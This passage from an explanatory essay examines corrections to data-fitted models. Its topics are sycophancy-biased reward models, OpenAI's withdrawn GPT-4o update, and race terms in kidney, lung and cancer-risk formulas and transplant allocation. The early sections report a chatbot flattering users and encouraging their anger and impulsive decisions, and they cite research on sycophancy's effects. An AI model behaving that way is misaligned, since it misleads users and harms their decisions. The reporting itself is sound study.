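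Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a correction works, whether it falls slightly or stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can succeed, shift the problem to another feature or go too far while every score on a fixed set of answers stays the same. The outcome depends on the language model, because training leads it to write answers outside the fixed set. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward and measuring its correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction removed a bias without causing another.

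### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update made it agree with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the shift worse. It called this an early assessment. Its account gives no results for the update without the added reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

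Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

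The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post could yet show whether these plans worked.

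### Whose taste should count?

A developer that decides people like agreeable answers too much can seem to be replacing their taste with its own. OpenAI says that its expert testers rely partly on "judgment and taste". The objection is strongest for questions of style. If two answers are correct and a user enjoys the longer one, the developer has little reason to call that preference a mistake. But a user who asks a factual question presumably wants the right answer, so a correction that favours it serves her purpose.

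People may also like an answer that affects them badly. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one about personal conflicts. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they became less willing to repair the conflict. So ratings can fail to reflect a change in what people intend to do. The experiments don't establish that this change was bad for them, since some may have been right not to apologise.

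A model trained on unadjusted ratings may still not reflect users' tastes, because the raters may be different people. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, but they haven't tested this. Replacing human raters with language models could make the trained model more flattering. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

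Another reply is to let users make the corrections themselves. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that draws inferences from a person's choices and presents them in plain language, so that the person can reject or change them. In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, these edits improved the system's predictions of unseen choices. A chatbot user who had picked a long answer because it was correct could similarly reject the inference that she likes long answers. This correction would bring the model closer to her preferences, though the paper did not test this with chatbots.

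OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several personalities and to look for ways to gather "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. But giving a model more information about its user may make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

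## Has removing race from medical formulas improved decisions?

The largest real-world test of removing a fitted term from a model to improve decisions comes from kidney medicine. For about two decades, American doctors used formulas that rated a Black patient's kidneys as healthier than those of a White patient with the same age, sex and blood test result. In 2021 two medical societies recommended a formula without race, and transplant centres later corrected the waiting times of thousands of Black patients.

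### The race term

The *glomerular filtration rate*, or GFR, is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. To measure it, doctors must inject a tracer and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Instead, they usually calculate an *estimated GFR*, or eGFR, from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

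Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues (2022), in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, trace the race term to a study of 1,628 kidney patients, 88% of them White. At any given GFR, Black patients had more creatinine in their blood, so a formula fitted to everyone underestimated their kidney function. The researchers made it more accurate by multiplying Black patients' results by 1.18. A formula from 2009 used 1.159:

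eGFR = 141 × min(c/κ, 1)^a × max(c/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black).

Here c is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives an additive model with one term for race.

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 is at four times κ. The formula gives him 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.9929^50, or 18.5, if he is White, and 21.4 if he is Black. Patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so he qualifies only if he is White. The 2021 formula gives him 19.7 regardless of race, so he qualifies either way.

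The researchers attributed the extra creatinine to greater muscle mass. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on 1,248 Americans with kidney disease. Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine than others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. In a formula fitted to these patients, being Black raised the GFR estimate by 12.8%. When the team added height, body composition and the creatinine in participants' urine, the race term still raised it by 8.7%. These measures explain about a third of the difference, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

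This pattern differs from the asthma pattern, in which intensive care made asthmatics look safer than they would have been at home. A GFR measurement shows how well the kidneys work now, which is what the doctor wants to know. Critics of the race term argued that it delayed care for a group with high rates of kidney failure, and that race is a crude category. A man with one Black and one White parent might see a kidney specialist sooner if his doctor recorded him as White.

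### What the new formula did to accuracy

The research group that develops these formulas tested several versions on 4,050 people with measured GFR, 579 of them Black. One version was the 2009 formula with its race term deleted. Another was refitted without race and became the 2021 formula. The group also tried using cystatin C, a protein that nearly all cells produce. In the table, a positive error means the estimate was too high.

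| Formula | Median error, Black people | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black people | Within 30% of measured GFR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
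| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Cystatin C alone, without race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |

With creatinine alone, removing race widened the gap between the errors for Black and non-Black patients from 3.2 to 7.6, whether the researchers deleted the race term or refitted the formula without it. After deletion, the whole gap came from errors in Black patients' estimates, while refitting split it between the groups. Changing the share of Black people in the training data moved error from one group to the other but left the gap the same size.

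The new formula raised the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value from 85% to 87% for Black participants, but lowered it for everyone else. Across all 4,050 people, the share fell from about 89% to 87%, a loss of accuracy one would expect. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues report the rise from 85% to 87% without saying that it applies only to Black participants.

Most of the people the new formula reclassifies are not Black. Doctors commonly treat an eGFR below 60 as a sign of kidney disease. The developers projected that the new formula would raise the number of Black American adults below 60 from 2.1 to 2.7 million, and lower the number of other adults below 60 from 14.8 to 11.3 million. These projections count changes in classification and don't measure effects on health. Some Black patients could get treatment earlier, and others could get a diagnosis they don't need. Some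 patients who aren't Black could miss a diagnosis they do need.

### Whose data does the race term fit?

The 2021 recommendation followed a dispute over whether the race term was accurate. Zelnick and colleagues had studied Black Americans whose measured GFR was below 45 and found that the 2009 formula overestimated their GFR, and that removing the race term reduced the error. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates*, used data from the same group of patients to reply that the study's method was at fault.

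Three imaginary patients illustrate their objection. They have the same age, sex and creatinine, but their measured GFRs are 35, 45 and 55. A formula based on those three inputs must give them all the same estimate, and the best one is 45. A researcher who looks only at patients measured below 45 will see just the first and conclude that the formula is 10 too high, while one who looks only at those above 45 will conclude that it is 10 too low.

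The real data followed this pattern. Among people measured below 45, the formula's estimates were too high by 4.0 for Black participants, but also by 3.2 for the others, who had no race adjustment. Above 45, the estimates were too low for both groups. Among Black participants whose *estimate* was below 45, the average error was −0.7, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Doctors see the estimate and not the measured value, so grouping people by estimate fits the decision better. Hsu and colleagues concluded that removing race would introduce bias.

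Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*. Removing the race term reduced the error in 10 of the 11 studies that tested the 2009 formula on Black adults, but most of those studies took place outside the United States. The table shows some of them.

| Black participants | Typical error with race term | Typical error without it |
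|---|---|---|
| Congo and Ivory Coast | +13.3 | 0.0 |
| Patients at a British hospital | +20.0 | +7.0 |
| People with sickle cell disease in France | +30.5 | +12.8 |
| Americans with HIV | +9.1 | −3.9 |
| Americans without HIV, same study | +5.1 | −8.2 |
| Americans in ten pooled studies | 0.0 | −4.0 |

None of the three American studies, including the one by Zelnick and colleagues, gives a clear reason to drop the race term in the United States. One of the other two found a smaller error without the term for people with HIV but a larger one for people without HIV. The other, in the last row, found no error when the formula included the term, but it isn't independent evidence because the developers had fitted the formula to the same 2,601 Black participants.

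An association can therefore hold in one set of data but not in another. The 16% increase was accurate for Black Americans in certain studies, but hospitals elsewhere applied it to people for whom it was not. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues cite a European study in which Black patients had only 8% more creatinine than White patients with a similar GFR. The formula's apparent error also depends on how researchers measure GFR. When the formula's developers adjusted their test data for differences between measurement methods, the overestimate of 3.7 for Black people disappeared and the formula underestimated GFR for everyone else.

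A later meta-analysis left the question open. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) combined tests of creatinine formulas and found that the estimates were too low by an average of 2.1 for Black participants and 1.3 for others. The results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. The average provides little evidence about the race term because it combines formulas that include race, formulas with the term deleted and formulas refitted without it.

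Researchers on both sides agree more about cystatin C. In the study by Yan and colleagues, formulas using only cystatin C were off by 0.5 for Black participants and 0.1 for others. Hsu and colleagues found practically no difference in cystatin C between Black and other participants with the same GFR, so a formula that uses it can leave out race. However, the test costs more than a creatinine test, and many laboratories do not offer it.

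The choice of test affects many diagnoses. An, Mokwatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, applied the race-free formulas to a survey of 9,691 American adults. When they used creatinine alone instead of creatinine and cystatin C together, about 25% of Black participants and 13% of the others were classified at a worse stage of kidney disease. Estimates that included cystatin C also improved predictions of who would die, while estimates from creatinine alone did not.

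### Waiting time for a transplant

The new formula has most clearly affected the transplant waiting list, where patients who have waited longer get higher priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based eGFR calculations from July 2022. It then required every kidney programme to look for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to backdate their waiting time. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, the second policy took effect on 5 January 2023. Programmes had a year to comply.

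Patients needed an old laboratory result to prove they had qualified earlier. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed the 274 Black patients on one Chicago hospital's kidney transplant list who were eligible for review. Of these, 109 gained waiting time. The average gain was 2.7 years, the median was 1.7 and the largest was 21. Another 104 gained none because the hospital could not find the records it needed. Of the rest, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a kidney and 9 had died.

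By July 2024, 27 of the 109 patients had received a transplant. Obayemi and colleagues write that the extra time "undoubtedly saved the lives" of patients, and point out that only about 41% of people survive five years on dialysis. But they did not compare the 109 with similar patients who gained no time, so the study can't show how many of the 27 would have received a kidney anyway.

National data provide better evidence on that question. A study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, and HealthDay reports that 21,119 people received credit for extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then levelled off. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy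 to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the rate rose for Black patients whether they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

The study compares transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes in the same months could have contributed to the difference. A second national analysis, which CU Anschutz describes, found that 32% of Black patients' listings received extra time in the first year. It also found that the patients who received extra time were more likely than those who didn't to get a kidney from a deceased donor. They were also older and more often women, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect the chance of a transplant.

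OPTN (2024) compared the first two years of the new formula with the period before it. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points, and a Black patient's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 points.

These results are much stronger evidence than projections of who would move to another category, because they are counts of operations that took place. They still don't show that the policy saved lives. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black patients, but they fell in every other group too, and the OPTN warned in an early monitoring report that the policy might not be the cause. Because kidneys are scarce, giving one to a different patient lengthens the wait of the patient who would have received it, so a full count of lives saved would have to include everyone on the list. The overall transplant rate was rising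 during Khazanchi's study, which may have partly offset these longer waits.

The most accurate formula might not give the fairest waiting times. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes a study of how long patients could wait on the transplant list before their kidneys failed, if an eGFR formula decided when they joined it. With the race-free creatinine formula, Black patients had 23 months on average and White patients had 22. With the more accurate formula, which adds cystatin C, Black patients had 21 months and White patients had 26. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the five-month gap is real, the creatinine formula may equalise the wait because it underestimates Black patients' kidney function and so puts them on the list earlier.

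### Kidneys from Black donors

Race also affected which donated kidneys surgeons used. The Kidney Donor Profile Index ranks deceased donors' kidneys from 0% to 100%, and a higher score means the kidney is expected to fail sooner. The index rated kidneys from Black donors as worse until 2024, when the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network removed race and the donor's hepatitis C status from the formula. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026) compares how many kidneys surgeons transplanted before and after the change.

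| Index | Black donors' kidneys used, before | Black donors' kidneys used, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% (best) | 296 of 300 (98.7%) | 680 of 711 (95.6%) |
| 21–34% | 446 of 478 (93.3%) | 415 of 452 (91.8%) |
| 35–85% | 1,534 of 1,943 (79.0%) | 1,405 of 1,935 (72.6%) |
| 86–100% (worst) | 562 of 1,519 (37.0%) | 265 of 770 (34.4%) |
| All | 2,838 of 4,240 (66.9%) | 2,765 of 3,868 (71.5%) |

The rate of use rose overall even though it fell in every category, because so many kidneys moved to better categories. Before the change, 36% of Black donors' kidneys were in the worst category, and afterwards only 20% were. If surgeons had kept using kidneys in each category at the old rate, they would have used 75.9% of the kidneys instead of 71.5%. They seem to have responded to the new scores but also judged the kidneys by other signs.

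Use of other donors' kidneys also rose, from 70.1% to 72.1%, so the new index probably explains only part of the increase for Black donors' kidneys. These figures don't measure how recipients fared. If kidneys from Black donors do fail sooner, some recipients will need another transplant earlier than they would have with a different kidney, although a kidney helps no one if it goes unused.

### Cancer drugs and clinical trials

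A lower eGFR helps a patient who needs a transplant but can hurt one who needs a drug. The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug when kidney function is poor. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues expect that under the 2021 formula, more Black patients will get early treatment that protects their kidneys. They also expect doctors to cut more doses needlessly and to stop drugs such as metformin, a diabetes medicine that patients should avoid when their eGFR is below 30.

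The stakes are higher in cancer care. Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, report that doctors commonly require a GFR of at least 60 before giving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. Many trials of cancer treatments also exclude patients with a low GFR.

A 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 has an eGFR of 62 under the 2009 formula and 58 under the 2021 formula, so the change makes him ineligible for cisplatin. For a White man of the same age with a creatinine of 1.3, the estimate rises from 59 to 63, and he becomes eligible. Whether either change is good for the patient depends on his true GFR. The Black man is better off without cisplatin if the old formula overestimated his GFR, and worse off if the new one underestimates it. In the developers' test data, the two formulas were wrong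 by almost the same amount in opposite directions for Black patients, so neither outcome is clearly more likely.

Research has not shown whether these changes of category lead to more deaths from cancer or more kidney damage. Costa e Silva and colleagues note that no data link the usual standards of eGFR accuracy to harm in cancer patients. But they cite a study in which patients whose creatinine and cystatin C estimates disagreed widely had more adverse events from drugs that the kidneys clear. This suggests that inaccurate estimates can harm people, although the study was not about race.

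For many cancer patients, weight loss distorts the GFR estimate more than race does. Patients who have lost muscle produce less creatinine, so their kidneys look healthier than they are. In one large study, a creatinine formula overestimated GFR by a median of 16.8 in patients with a body mass index below 20. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* (2026) adds that the cohorts behind the race-free formulas typically did not include people with cancer. When an estimate falls near a cut-off, a doctor can add a cystatin C test or have GFR measured directly, and neither requires an assumption about race.

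### A formula that sent more Black patients to screening

In other formulas, removing race can reduce the care Black patients receive. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used records of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Doctors could use such predictions to decide whom to screen.

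A family history of the disease usually raises a person's risk. White participants who reported one had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not, but among Black participants the odds were about the same either way (0.98). Zink and colleagues think this is largely because Black participants' family histories were less well recorded. Black participants were more likely to say they did not know their family history and less likely to report a positive one, even though they had higher cancer rates. "No family history" is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one, because it may only mean that nobody asked or that relatives never got a diagnosis.

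The researchers trained one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ between the two groups.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Including race increased the AUC very little, and the gain across all participants could have been chance (p = 0.057). But the model without race underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and including race improved calibration for both groups. So a clinic that offered screening to the half of patients with the highest predicted risk would screen more Black patients if its model included race.

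Missing family histories probably explain only a small part of that shift. In the model with race, Black participants without a known family history had 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. If one in ten of them really had a family history, and it raised their odds as much as it did for White participants, the group's average odds would rise by only about 7%, not 38%. Zink and colleagues also mention differences in screening, access to care and environment, which probably matter more. The case for including race in this model doesn't depend on the explanation, because a higher risk is a reason for screening whatever its cause.

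This study too measured only predictions and categories. No clinic used either model, so the study can't show that including race would lead to earlier diagnoses or fewer deaths. It does show that the effect of removing race depends on whether the race term raises or lowers a patient's estimated risk. The kidney formula's race term made Black patients look healthier, which kept some of them from care. The race term in this study made them look more at risk and would have brought them more care.

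### Lung function

Doctors test the lungs by comparing how much air a patient can breathe out with what they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades they also expected less from Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek et al., 2025) traces the practice to the nineteenth century, when a plantation doctor used lower readings from enslaved people to defend slavery. A 1974 comparison of Black and White asbestos workers found a 13% difference but didn't properly account for living conditions, and manufacturers built versions of that figure into their equipment.

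Suppose a healthy person should breathe out 4.0 litres and a patient manages 3.2, which is 80% of the expected amount. If the formula lowers the expected amount by 13% because he is Black, the same breath counts as 92%, and a doctor may miss his lung disease. The lower expected amount may fit the data and still mislead the doctor if poverty or polluted air damaged the comparison group's lungs, because the damage is then counted as normal.

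In 2023 the American and European societies for lung medicine endorsed equations that average across groups and ignore race. According to projections summarised by Horsfall and colleagues, Black and Asian candidates would wait 4.3 days less for a lung transplant, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more. Twice as many Black adults would be eligible for compensation for lung damage, but more would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting.

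The same lower score could keep a patient from having an operation. In a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% to 53% with the race-neutral equations. Some of the patients no longer referred might have had lungs too weak for surgery, and others might have lost a chance of a cure, but hypothetical cases can't show how many there would be of each.

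## What justifies departing from the data, and who should decide?

The Pittsburgh doctors distrusted the asthma pattern because they thought prompt treatment had produced it. Some opponents of race terms in medicine have a different objection. They think doctors should not treat patients according to race, even where race predicts illness. Developers who correct a model usually have one of four kinds of reason, and each kind needs different evidence.

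| Reason | Example | Evidence it needs | Who can best judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Asthma looks safe because asthmatics had intensive care | Who had which treatment, and how well it works | Doctors and researchers who know how hospitals treated the patients |
| Unequal costs | A missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm | How much harm each error does | Patients, and the institution that pays |
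| Moral | Paying a bill early should never lower a credit score | An argument for the principle, and an estimate of who gains and who loses | Someone who answers to the people affected |
| Legal or explanatory | A lender may not mark down elderly applicants for their age | The text of the law, and a test that the model complies | Lawmakers, regulators and courts |

A causal reason is a claim about facts, so evidence can refute it. If the asthmatics had in fact received ordinary care, the doctors' explanation would be wrong. But showing that a pattern is real doesn't refute a moral reason for ignoring it. People who pay early might really default more often, perhaps because some tidy up their accounts before borrowing heavily. A lender could accept this and still refuse to penalise early payment. If it instead dismissed the pattern as noise, more data might prove it wrong.

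The law sometimes requires a model to depart from its data. Under the American rules on equal credit opportunity, a statistical credit score may use an applicant's age only if it assigns no "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant (Code of Federal Regulations (2014)), meaning one who is 62 or older (BankersOnline). The rule works like a monotonicity constraint and applies even if older borrowers default more. A lender can't avoid it by giving elderly applicants a separate scoring formula for a narrow age range, because the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, treats that as using age in the score.

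An American lender must also tell applicants why it refused them. This requirement is a weaker justification for correcting a model, since a lender can truthfully report a strange reason. It becomes stronger when nobody can explain the model's output, and the lender then has to weigh being able to explain its decisions against the accuracy it would lose.

### How unequal costs set a cut-off

Suppose a child has a probability p of having sepsis. If doctors treat the child, there is a probability of 1 − p that they have raised a false alarm. If they don't, there is a probability of p that they have missed a case. Treatment is the better choice when

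p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Rearranging this gives a cut-off, p\*, above which doctors should treat:

p\* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for treatment is a 1% risk. Among 1,000 children who each have a 2% risk, treating everyone produces 980 false alarms, or 980 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Treating no one misses 20 cases, or 20 × 99 = 1,980 units. Doctors should therefore treat all 1,000 children, although 98% are healthy.

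The cost of a miss is easy to overstate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the same cut-off from the costs and benefits of each possible result, and applies it to judges deciding whether to detain someone before trial. In its example, detaining someone costs 1 and preventing a crime is worth 2. The cut-off is then 50%, because a judge who releases someone who would have offended loses the benefit of 2 but avoids the detention cost of 1, a net loss of 1. Counting that miss as a loss of 2 would put the cut-off at one in three.

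The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a cut-off that doctors already use how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. This assumes that they set the cut-off where the benefits of acting equal the drawbacks. The table applies this to cut-offs from three studies. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children with a fever. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) covers heart disease and two cancers, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) covers diabetes.

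| Decision | Cut-off | False alarms worth one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Take a child's urine sample with a catheter | 2% | 49 |
| Give the child antibiotics after the urine test | 5% | 19 |
| Prescribe statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 12 |
| Prescribe drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 59 |
| Scan for lung cancer | 2% | 49 |
| Screen for diabetes | 1.5% | 66 |

A patient who thinks 49 needless catheters are too many for one missed infection disagrees about costs, and more accurate predictions won't settle that.

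### When moving the cut-off is better than changing the prediction

If the only reason to depart from the data is that one kind of error is worse than the other, it is better to lower the cut-off and leave the predictions as they are. The Pittsburgh rule learner treated a missed death as 30 times worse than a needless admission. With well-calibrated probabilities, a hospital could apply the same weighting by admitting everyone whose risk is above 1/31, or 3.2%. It could also multiply every patient's odds of dying by 30 and admit those above 50%. Both methods admit the same people, but the second would report a 79% risk of death for a patient whose real risk is 10.9%. Anyone who used that number for another purpose, such as advising the family, would be badly misled.

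Developers often inflate predictions in this way when they rebalance their training data so that a rare outcome appears more often. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome without improving its AUC. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, citing earlier research, notes that changing the cut-off instead sometimes brings similar gains without harming calibration. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a recent study from Vietnam, every model overestimated the risk of death after rebalancing, although the test set contained only 13 deaths.

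Changing the cut-off is a poor remedy for the asthma pattern because the model is wrong about one particular group. Lowering the hospital's cut-off from 10% to 7% would admit asthmatics with a predicted risk of 7.5%, but it would also admit every other patient between 7% and 10%. Applying the 7% cut-off only to asthmatics would correct their admission decisions just as adding 0.39 to their risk scores would, but it would leave the misleading 7.5% in place for anyone who uses the model for something else.

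The physician's reason for keeping the sepsis model's predicted risk high at the lowest blood pressures was also that missing sepsis does more harm than a false alarm, but the prediction did not have to reflect that difference. Suppose a very low reading has a 20% chance of being genuine, in which case the risk of sepsis is 40%, and an 80% chance of being an error, in which case the risk is 0.5%. The best estimate of the risk is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 8.4%, far above a cut-off of 1%. The physician could enter 8.4% and use the cut-off to account for the difference in harm.

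### Can more information make a decision worse?

Corrections that remove a feature face a mathematical objection. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) proves that a doctor who uses information optimally cannot do worse, on average, by having more of it.

Suppose two equally large groups of patients look the same apart from one feature, such as race. One group has a 1% risk of a disease and the other 5%. Screening costs 0.02 per person, and finding a case is worth 1, so the cut-off is 2%. A doctor who can't tell the groups apart sees a 3% risk for everyone and screens them all, for an average gain of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. A doctor who can tell them apart screens only the second group. Each of its members gains 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, which averages 0.015 over everyone. In general,

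value of the feature = (share of people whose best treatment it changes) × (their average gain).

Here that is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the risks were 3% and 5%, the doctor would screen both groups anyway and the feature would be worth nothing. Its value is never negative, because the doctor can always ignore it.

The proof does not justify keeping the asthma pattern. Manski and colleagues assume that the doctor knows accurate probabilities, that the predicted outcome is not a proxy, and that the risk of illness is fixed before the doctor acts. But a pneumonia patient's risk of death depends on the treatment the doctor chooses. Raising the asthmatics' predicted risk to 30% also adds knowledge about treatment that the records lack. It discards nothing, since the doctor still uses asthma to decide. The proof is a stronger objection when someone deletes an informative feature for moral reasons.

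Doctors may also use information badly, like the idealised doctor who withheld a helpful treatment because she was wrong about how past patients had been treated. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect knowledge can lead doctors to decide badly, but they would rather improve that knowledge than withhold a predictor.

Leaving out a feature can do little harm to decisions even when it makes predictions much worse. Coots and colleagues averaged race out of three risk models, assuming that the original versions were accurate. At least 95% of people got the same recommendation with or without race. Most of the others had risks near the cut-off, where acting and not acting are about equally good. For heart disease, using race was worth as much as treating two more people per 10,000 who needed it, with no downside. The model without race was worth 388 on the same scale.

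Including race in the model is more valuable when treatment is scarce. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could have statins, many of those refused would be well above the 7.5% at which the drugs start to help. Using race would then gain Black patients about 80 per 10,000, in addition to the 533 they would gain from the model without it. A developer can therefore justify dropping a feature for moral reasons much more easily when everyone who would benefit can have the treatment.

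Some people would accept such a loss for the sake of equality. Manski and colleagues describe a patient who would rather she and another patient both get the worse of two treatments than be the only one to get the better treatment. The proof doesn't apply to her choice, because she isn't trying to maximise her own health. Jones and Cerdeña, two critics interviewed by The EDU Ledger, argue that using race in medicine makes the concept of race seem legitimate, which is a harm the calculation leaves out. Manski and Mullahy replied that doctors will need race only until they can measure what it stands in for, such as exposure to pollution.

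### Rules that hurt the people they protect

Moral corrections are often fairness rules, such as a ban on using race or a demand for equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that these rules can harm the groups they are meant to help. Their example is COMPAS, a gender-neutral score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who followed the score would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released.

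Diabetes screening gives a similar result. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient whose risk is 1.15% according to a model that ignores race. This is below the 1.5% cut-off, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that prediction have diabetes. Across their sample, using this model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who should expect to benefit, and give it to about 9% of White patients who should not expect to benefit. Requiring equal screening rates doesn't help either, because doctors would have to screen White patients with a risk of just 1%, but Asian patients only above about 2.5%. In lending, *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that a fairness rule can lead a bank to lend to people who will probably default, which damages their group's credit scores.

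However, Corbett-Davies and Goel want decisions to follow the best estimate of a person's real risk, not every pattern in the data. They warn that records of arrests for minor crimes overstate that risk for Black people. Correcting a biased label, or a pattern that past treatment produced, serves the same aim. They object to rules that developers impose without asking how those rules affect people.

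In 2022, UTICalc's developers removed race and added two other features, the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted. The new version came closer to finding the same share of infections in Black children as in others, and its advice on catheters changed for 77 of 292 children. Anderson and colleagues estimated how well the resulting decisions would serve the children, using a scale based on costs to patients and insurers. The score barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between the racial groups narrowed, but by an amount that could be due to chance. Because the developers added two features when they removed race, the comparison can't isolate the effect of race.

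Officials can sometimes see how much a fairer policy would reduce a program's overall benefit before they decide whether to adopt it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court so that fewer people miss their hearings and risk arrest. Black residents live farther from court, so their rides cost more. Maximizing appearances within the budget brings in 730 extra people, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides brings in 710. A statistician can calculate this difference of 20 people, but officials who answer to the city's residents should decide whether to accept it.

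### What if the expert is wrong?

Experts can be wrong where the data are right. The wind farm researchers nearly smoothed away a price response that turned out to be sensible, and the data scientists who edited a loan model disagreed about how it should treat people with little debt. Expert judgement can also be biased. Manski and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors assess pain and heart risk less reliably in Black patients.

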